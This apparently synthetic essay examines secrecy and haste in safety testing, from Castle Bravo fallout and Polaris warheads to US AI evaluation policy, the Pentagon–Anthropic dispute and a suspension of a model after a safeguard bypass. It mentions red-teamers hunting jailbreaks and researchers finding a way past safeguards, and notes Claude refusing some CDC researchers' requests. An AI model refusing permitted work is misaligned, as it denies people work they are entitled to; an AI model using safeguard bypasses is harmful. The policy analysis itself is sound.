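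Secrecy had more to do with the lack of warnings. Before the test series began, the public learned only that there would be tests in the Pacific that year. Rongelap's leaders heard in February that tests were coming at Bikini, but nobody told them what to do if ash fell. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, decided on his own to close the wells and cisterns. Officials could have told people to stay indoors, wash and avoid open water without revealing anything about the bomb, just as the Army could have used its cover story at Trinity to warn people. Officials probably didn't give this advice partly because they did not expect fallout on Rongelap.

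### The Lucky Dragon and the official account

The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, was about 85 miles east of Bikini when the bomb exploded. Different accounts place it between 14 and 25 miles outside the official Danger Area. Officials had drawn that boundary to keep foreign observers from learning about the bombs, but sailors could easily have mistaken it for the limit of where fallout might land. The crew did not know that a test was imminent, and the aircraft that searched the area beforehand missed the boat. Afterwards, the US Navy enlarged the Danger Area from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles.

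The boat reached Japan on 14 March with its crew ill. Japanese doctors asked what was in the ash, and American specialists refused to say for security reasons, as the National Security Archive recounts. The composition of the ash did offer clues to the bomb's design. But Japanese chemists analysed samples themselves and found an unusual form of uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, used their results to work out that the bomb got much of its energy from splitting ordinary uranium. The refusal kept useful information from the doctors without protecting the secret for long.

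Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in September. American doctors tended to blame his many blood transfusions, while others blamed the radiation. It is unclear whether knowing the composition of the ash would have saved him.

Officials disclosed the accident in stages, mostly under pressure. *Draft AEC-DOD Statement* (Salisbury, 1954), circulated on 5 March, gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wording to use if journalists asked. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, objected to withholding a press release "unless forced to do so", partly because the islanders were under American protection.

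| Date | What the AEC told the public |
|---|---|
| 11 March 1954 | 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been exposed to some radioactivity, nobody had burns and all were well |
| 31 March 1954 | The wind had shifted and carried fallout onto inhabited islands |
| February 1955 | Fallout had covered a cigar-shaped area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide |

The statement that nobody had burns may have been technically accurate on 11 March, because radiation burns took two to four weeks to appear. But 18 of the evacuees had already complained of itching and burning when they reached the Navy hospital.

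Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, publicly blamed the wind for the accident. In Strauss (1954), *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, he released only the parts of a report to President Eisenhower that would not endanger national security. Nine days later, the task force told the AEC that the forecast had been nearly right, since the upper winds had differed from it by about ten degrees, within the usual margin of error. The public explanation mattered because it suggested that better forecasts would prevent another accident, when planners actually needed a much larger exclusion area to account for the height and width of the cloud.

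People inside the programme had a detailed analysis of the fallout within about a week. Civil defence officials and the public waited almost a year for a reasonably full account, although they might have had to deal with the same kind of fallout in a war. The AEC could have published the extent of the contaminated area much earlier, but doing so would have helped foreign scientists estimate the bomb's power.

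Secrecy also made the task force's own conduct hard to check. A plan from before the operation called for audio recordings of the radiation safety office at critical moments, but the final report contains no transcripts. Kunkle and Ristvet think the commanders may have dropped the plan or left out recordings that reflected badly on them.

Secret paperwork also led a Marshallese senator to conclude that officials had planned to expose the islanders. American doctors studied the islanders after the evacuation under the name Project 4.1, but a list of scientific projects dated November 1953, before the exposure, includes that study. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that the study was added to the list later. Reissuing a secret document was so difficult that staff attached changes to the original on slips of paper, and nobody dated the slips in the copy that became public. Several planning documents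 support this explanation because they don't mention the study. But the islanders had little reason to trust such an explanation from institutions that had exposed them and then misled the public.

### The case for secrecy

Some true information helps people do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an information hazard in a 2011 paper and distinguished several kinds. One is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Another is a general idea that suggests which approach to try. A third is attention, when a publication singles out a dangerous item among many that are already public. A system card can create this last hazard without including any instructions. If testers report that a model was most helpful with one step in making a pathogen, an attacker learns which step to ask about.

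In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They asked whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could use it to develop a fix and distribute that fix widely. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the maker can send a fix to millions of computers. Publishing a better way to imitate voices may help attackers more, because there is no similar fix to send to the people who might be fooled. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned against simply copying computer security's practices in AI.

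Even computer security uses secrecy for a limited time. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after an agreed period, often 45 or 90 days. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding the flaw themselves. If the maker takes 45 days to repair it, there is a 36% chance that attackers find it first, whereas immediate publication would reveal it to them at once. If the maker leaves the flaw alone for a year, the chance rises to 97%, and users spend that year not knowing they should protect themselves. The deadline is mainly meant to stop makers from using secrecy as a reason to delay repairs.

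Some checks are possible only in secret. A company cannot easily find out whether its model would help design a nuclear weapon, because its staff should not know the right answers. Government experts who do know them can question the model in a classified facility, where dangerous answers stay contained. The developer reduces the model's safeguards beforehand so that the experts can see its full capabilities. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration had built a classifier to separate harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. That work drew on knowledge that a fully public process could not have used.

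Testers also need to keep questions secret from the models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the government's testing centre. Max Fenkell of Scale said the company withholds the data because models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores unreliable. Scale could still publish the main results. The roughly 30 models tested were right about half the time on average and usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

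There is also a strategic argument for secrecy, because developers in Armstrong and colleagues' race model may take fewer risks when they know less about each other's capabilities. Together, these arguments are strong reasons to hide exploits, test questions and some capability results, but much weaker reasons to hide that a check took place, how long it lasted or whether a reviewer objected. The exception is when the result alone is sensitive, since thieves could learn that a model is worth stealing from an announcement that it has passed a classified threshold.

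### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this arrangement concentrates authority without outside validation and leaves no technically qualified party able to catch errors.

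A dangerous model may reach the public without the review if the NSA sets the threshold too high, and a participating developer may delay a fairly harmless one if the threshold is too low. A developer that disagrees with a decision may not be able to see the standard, which would make it hard to show that the NSA is wrong.

Liu proposes keeping the threshold classified and having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, to assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who work on cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable.

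The proposal would bring in more expert reviewers at little risk to security. The reviewers would not be fully independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and provide most of their funding. The government could test their value by having them classify a sample of models without seeing the NSA's decisions. It could then publish how often the reviewers and the agency disagreed, while keeping the threshold secret.

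Liu also objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, the organisations that receive a covered model before the public does. She wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. There is much less reason for secrecy here, because an attacker gains little from knowing what qualifies a water company for early access. Published criteria would also let a company that was turned down see why and try to meet the standard.

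### A testing centre that has stopped publishing

CAISSI could give the public an independent view of developers' claims, but it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. Some of its joint work still reaches the public, such as the DualChem benchmark, but Scale published that, and a company's account of a test does not replace the government's own findings about particular models.

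The centre also lacks a permanent leader. Its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, is now acting director. The centre's annual budget is only $10 million, and twenty of the unpublished flaws that EquiStamp would need for a harder benchmark would cost between a tenth and a fifth of that.

Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could change or soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national-security matter, which leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

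Others think the new arrangement could help. An office close to President Trump might get more attention and perhaps more money, and a small centre without a leader could use both. Its warnings might also reach someone with enough influence to delay a launch. This argument is reasonable, particularly since independence does little for a centre that cannot afford the tests. But the gain depends on whether the White House wants to hear bad news, which is hard to judge because of the halt in publication. If the centre finds a serious flaw and the launch goes ahead anyway, outsiders may never know that anyone objected.

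### Late and missing system cards

Even without a classified threshold, developers can leave the public uninformed by releasing a model without its system card or publishing the card weeks later, as several did in 2025.

| Model | First public access | System or model card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
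| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

The developers had some arguments on their side. OpenAI first offered deep research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and published the card as it widened access. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model. That judgement about the model's risks may have been fair, but OpenAI made it alone, and outsiders had less evidence to question it.

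A late card suggests, but does not prove, that the tests were late. It is stronger evidence when most developers publish promptly. Suppose that 80% of models have had proper testing and that developers publish cards on time for 90% of those, but never for untested models. A model without a card then has only a 29% chance of having been tested. If developers publish on time for only half of the tested models, the chance rises to 67%, and it is harder to distinguish a careless developer from a careful one that is slow to publish.

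The 2026 record is better in some respects. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card with the model and later corrected it publicly. System cards usually accompany a public release, but in April Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview without offering the model to the general public. When OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, it also removed the usual occasion for telling the public what the tests had found.

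Internal deployment leaves outsiders with even less information. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for several weeks before the card appeared. In the months before Google's break-ins became public, outsiders could not ask whether the company had checked its controls, because they did not know there had been a failure.

Developers have some good reasons for keeping internal models secret. Rivals can learn from an early announcement what is possible, and thieves can learn where to look. An announcement can also mislead people, since a model may change considerably before release. But a developer can give a regulator or an outside evaluator a confidential account of the model and its tests, and tell the public that it has done so. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, but would no longer have to rely entirely on the company that wants to use the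 model.

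## When governments press for earlier deployment

A government can be a technology's biggest customer as well as its regulator. If it fears an attack or an epidemic, it may want the technology in use before engineers have finished checking it.

Governments can have a good argument for haste. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack each month and a working defence would prevent 4,000 units of harm. A month's delay then adds 40 units of expected harm. The extra test in the earlier example was worth only 30, so the government should deploy immediately. But this assumes that the defence works, and the case for skipping a test is weakest when nobody knows whether it does. If there is only a 25% chance that it works, a month's delay adds only 10 units of expected harm, and a test is worth much more because it will probably find a fault that engineers can repair.

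How a technology fails also matters. A faulty missile interceptor does no harm until someone relies on it, whereas a faulty vaccine can injure healthy people straight away.

A government in a hurry can exempt a project from tests, start production before the tests end or penalise suppliers who refuse its terms. Early production may cost only money if nobody uses the product until the test results are known.

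### The Polaris warhead

The US Navy had planned to send its first submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles to sea in 1963. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Navy moved the date to 1960. Submarines are hard to find, so their missiles could survive a surprise attack and so deter one. Many American officials also believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range missiles. They were wrong, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

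The Livermore laboratory designed the W47 warhead for the Polaris missile. A fire or a fall might set off the conventional explosives around the warhead's core at a single point, and a safe design would not produce a nuclear explosion if that happened. Livermore tested the design by setting off the explosives this way on 14 October 1958, and the result was a nuclear explosion equal to about 100 tons of TNT. Just over two weeks later, the United States stopped nuclear testing under a moratorium with Britain and the Soviet Union.

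Livermore could no longer test a safer core by exploding one, so it added a mechanical safety device. A neutron-absorbing wire inside the core would stop a chain reaction in an accident, and a small motor pulled the wire out when the warhead armed. If the wire got stuck, the warhead would not work. Engineers could run the motor on a bench but could not test the device by setting off a complete warhead. The first Polaris submarine left on patrol with 16 missiles in November 1960.

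The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 by resuming its tests. On 6 May 1962 the submerged submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile from the stockpile, and its warhead exploded 1,000 miles away. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* presents this as a full demonstration of the system. The test was very weak evidence of reliability, because even if three-quarters of the warheads had been duds, a single test would have succeeded one time in four. It also could not show what years in storage would do to the wire.

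In storage, the wire became brittle and could break or jam when the motor pulled it. Chuck Hansen, a historian who collected declassified records on American warheads, reported estimates from the mid-1960s that half to three-quarters would have failed. At the worst estimate, a submarine with 16 missiles carried about four working warheads. Livermore had to rebuild the warheads. The force may still have deterred an attack, because Soviet leaders did not know about the defect. But for several years American leaders did not know either, and could have relied on those missiles in a crisis.

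People at Livermore later disagreed about the lesson of the W47. Some saw it as proof that a nuclear stockpile needs regular test explosions. Ray Kidder, a physicist there, argued in 1987 that most such problems came from designs that had entered service without thorough testing. His explanation fits the W47 well, but in 1960 the Navy could not simply wait for a test, because nobody knew when the moratorium would end. It could still have checked how the wire aged, which did not require a nuclear explosion.

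### Missile defence by 2004

On 17 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding a defence against long-range missiles in 2004. Six days earlier, an interceptor had failed in a test because its kill vehicle, the part meant to hit the target, did not separate from the rocket. Interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight attempts since 1999. These tests used a slower substitute rocket, and the target carried a beacon that helped the system track it.

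The Pentagon had already freed the missile-defence programme from its usual procedure for setting requirements. In early 2003 the administration also proposed budget language that critics read as an exemption from operational testing, the realistic trials that US law requires before full production of a major weapon. Members of Congress objected, and officials said they did not intend to avoid such tests. Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told senators in March that the system would be about 90% effective against a North Korean missile. The interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of 24% to 91% per interceptor. Aldridge's figure could be right if several interceptors were fired at each missile, but only if they did not share a fault.

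The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in August 2003 that only two of the system's ten critical technologies were mature. In April 2004 it warned that the system would go on alert with its effectiveness "largely unproven". The 2004 date, like the date of the Potsdam conference that put pressure on the Trinity test, did not depend on engineering progress.

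The Pentagon placed the first missile interceptor in its Alaskan silo in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not leave the ground. In June 2006, as North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile, the Pentagon reportedly switched the system from testing to operational use. No interceptor of the type in the silos had yet hit a target. The North Korean missile broke up soon after launch. An interceptor of that type first hit a target in September.

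Supporters thought some protection was better than none. North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and a limited defence might stop one missile or make its leaders doubt that an attack would succeed. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the military would learn by deploying a system, using it and improving it. Supporters also pointed to JSTARS, a radar aircraft that the Air Force used successfully in the 1991 Gulf War while still developing it.

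These are fair arguments for installing a few interceptors, provided that testing continues and leaders don't take more risks because they feel protected, but they are weaker arguments for building many. The Pentagon later installed interceptors with a new kill vehicle before it had hit a target. The new vehicle failed two tests in 2010, and GAO reported that the cost of proving the design and repairing the interceptors had risen from $236 million to more than $1 billion. It first hit a target in June 2014.

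### The Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government again paid for production before testing was complete, this time of COVID-19 vaccines. But this time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the product from the public until it had the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in early 2021 that vaccine companies had saved time by overlapping steps they usually take one after another.

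| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials | One after another | Companies overlapped or combined them |
| Large trial | Often several years | At least 30,000 people in each of the first two, with results in about four months |
| Manufacture | Mostly after good results | During the trials |
| Safety follow-up | At least six months for full approval | A median of two months for emergency use |
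| FDA review | Often ten months or more | About three weeks for the first vaccine |

The large trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that participants soon caught it, not because companies made the trials smaller. By mid-November, Pfizer's trial had 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them in people who had received a placebo. Early manufacture did not weaken the check either, because if the vaccine had failed, the companies and the government would have thrown away the doses and lost their money.

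The FDA accepted less safety follow-up than full approval requires, but at least half the participants had to be two months past their final dose. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within six weeks, and two months of follow-up also gave some indication that protection would outlast the initial immune response.

The White House held up the FDA's guidance for about two weeks. The guidance set a two-month standard that made it almost impossible for a company to apply before the presidential election on 3 November. President Trump said on 23 September that he might not approve the guidance and that it sounded political. On 6 October, the FDA put the standard into a briefing paper for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job".

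The rule seems to have delayed the first vaccine only slightly. Pfizer announced strong results on 9 November and applied for authorization on 20 November, after reaching the safety minimum. The delay could have been longer than those 11 days, because Pfizer might have looked at its data sooner without the rule. About 2,500 Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day by mid-December, but the first doses covered only a small part of the population, so an earlier start would have prevented few of those deaths.

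Waiting may also have made people more willing to take the vaccine. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who would get it fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then recovered to 60% in November. The good trial results probably contributed to the recovery, so it cannot all be attributed to the FDA's firmness.

On 11 December, Trump's chief of staff reportedly told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the Pfizer vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening. By then the trial had met the minimum and the outside advisers had voted in favour, so the threat could not have removed a check, though it could have brought the authorisation forward by hours.

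A longer trial would not have found the rarest side effects. About 21,700 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's Covid-19 trial, so by the rule of three, a reaction that none of them had could still affect as many as one person in 7,000. Finding a reaction that affects one in 100,000 takes many more people, so health agencies had to look for such reactions after authorisation.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

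The US military now wants the newest AI models almost as soon as the public gets them. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), set out this policy in a memo to senior leaders and commanders on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He argues that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

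In a memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to schedule deliveries so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon is to treat the ability to meet this target as a primary criterion when it buys models. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the target as a mandate to deploy each model within 30 days, but the memo asks only for a schedule that makes this possible. The department's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* confirms that its staff are to get advanced models through a platform called GenAI.mil, which Hegseth wants to open to three million people.

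Hegseth wants officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it can waive many of the Pentagon's checks on AI, including its main directive on autonomous weapons, because they are department policy.

Safety can be a reason to adopt new models quickly, since newer ones often have better safeguards, as GPT-6 Astra did. A month of public use can also reveal faults, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. But the public does not use chatbots to plan air strikes, so public use reveals little about how a model will perform in combat.

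Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It says bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed adoption while competitors deployed their systems. Agencies must also ensure that no company can, without government approval, disable or substantially change a model that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

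The memorandum does require rigorous testing. It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for national security AI, the same time it gave them to speed up their buying procedures. The instruction to avoid delay applied immediately, so agencies were under pressure to adopt models for four months before the methods were due. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the promises about civil liberties as "lip service". The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting those liberties, but outsiders may have trouble checking whether they do, because part of the policy is in a classified annex.

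### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure the government can put on a developer that refuses its terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

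Anthropic's reasons were partly about safety checks. It did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how the model had been trained and tested and the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do when they wrote existing surveillance laws. A promise to obey the law does not address the concern about reliability, because a use can be lawful even if the model is not reliable enough for it.

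The Pentagon objected to a supplier making that judgement. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic said the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could not depend on that. The radio station WFMD reported that Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would barely have limited the military and Anthropic would have given up little by trusting the law, but each side wanted the final say on future uses.

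On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of Pentagon contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

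The lost contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, puts the contract's maximum value at $200 million, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its annualized revenue still passed $47 billion in May. Anthropic did not give in to the pressure, but a smaller company with fewer private customers might have had to.

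Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August | 25 September |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider ban on contractors | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to work in an operation |

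The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond losing a customer.

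The appeals court gave more weight to two incidents that Lin had found unpersuasive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges needed only to find the Pentagon's concern reasonable. In the first incident, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, Anthropic allegedly objected to a military operation. An executive had questioned Claude's use, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the Pentagon more broadly, arguing that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it means no harm.

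That argument justifies buying from someone else, and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons systems. It is a less convincing reason to punish a company for its limits, because other developers may then keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in October, warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). It is hard to tell whether the dispute has had this effect. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for classified Pentagon systems, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to agree.

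In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker (2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

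### Testing before military use

The court records also contain one of the few public descriptions of how the Pentagon tests a frontier model. Before the department approved a new version of Claude for operations, it and outside cloud companies ran their own security tests and evaluations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with set baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not supervise this work. Once the model was in use, it did not change, and Anthropic could not alter it or see the military's prompts. This description comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

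The procedure's strengths are that the testers did not work for the developer and that they tested the version the military used. Michael had warned of hidden biases and of performance that would degrade over time, but Lin pointed out that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss these problems.

The description does not cover how long the tests took, what result would have stopped a deployment, or whether the 30-day target has since shortened the tests. The Pentagon also has fewer people for this work. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that supervises operational weapons tests from 94 staff to 46, calling the work he removed redundant. Automation may make up for some of the loss, but realistic exercises with troops still take people and time.

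Pentagon policy requires realistic testing and a review by senior officials before the military fields most autonomous weapons. In June, Trump ordered an update of that policy within 90 days. Neither his memorandum nor Hegseth's sets a minimum like the FDA's two months. The Pentagon could publish a minimum for each type of use, such as a required number of exercises before a model helps select targets, and still keep the results of those exercises secret.

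## When governments ask developers to wait

While the Pentagon pressed for earlier access to new models, other parts of the US government began asking developers to hold them back. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using, and White House officials persuaded OpenAI to postpone the public release of one of its models. No law required either company to get approval before a launch. Officials relied on voluntary agreements, export controls and direct requests, and they gave the public few reasons for either decision.

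### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the earlier two. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer now took part, though these five companies did not include Meta.

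Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement doesn't include how long the tests lasted or how often they led a developer to change a model, so the total is weak evidence of how much the testing achieves.

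Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, gave one reason for doubt in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). She said CAISI has far fewer technical staff than the companies and less computing power to run their models, although she thought the new partnerships might help with both. The centre also has no permanent basis in law and no authority to delay a launch, so a developer that disagrees with its findings can release the model anyway.

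### What the June order provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, added a second route for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The text published by the White House sets out these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified set of tests and a classified threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
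3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary. The 30 days are a maximum, so a review could take less than a day. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, which understates the possible delay.

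The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious fault. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn of a fault it could repair. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a pathogen. Giving the government access to an unreleased model also increases the number of people who could leak or steal it, and the order calls for protections against this.

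The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from a new or existing law. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, so it does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law, which the department used ten days later.

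A draft in May reportedly gave the government up to 90 days. Officials argued for weeks over how strict the programme should be and whether it should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The shorter period was probably part of the compromise, though Axios doesn't directly say so.

Both the 30-day and 90-day periods have advantages. In the earlier jailbreak example, experts needed 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. If ten experts each worked 40 hours a week, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would raise the chance of missing it from less than 1% to about 18%. But 90 days is also a large part of the lead that one American developer usually has over another, and companies might well refuse to join a voluntary programme that made them wait that long.

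### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the test measures or the date when companies would start using the framework.

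Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI, which reportedly would not get the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, though outsiders cannot tell whether the framework was the cause.

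The reasons for keeping the NSA's tests secret do not apply to the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal.

The administration has since added a separate arrangement that relies more on the companies. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that he called morally binding. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the staff who run the controls. They agreed to hire the auditors and set up internal teams by the end of 2026, and the committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The force's officials have since met the developers, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

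An auditor inside a company could see far more than a government tester with 30 days' access. But companies hire their own auditors, and a moral obligation is hard to enforce against a company in a hurry.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

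In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards. The US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a narrower way past the safeguards within two days of the launch.

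| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon told senior officials about its finding |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 |
| 16 June | Bloomberg published the letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the ban |
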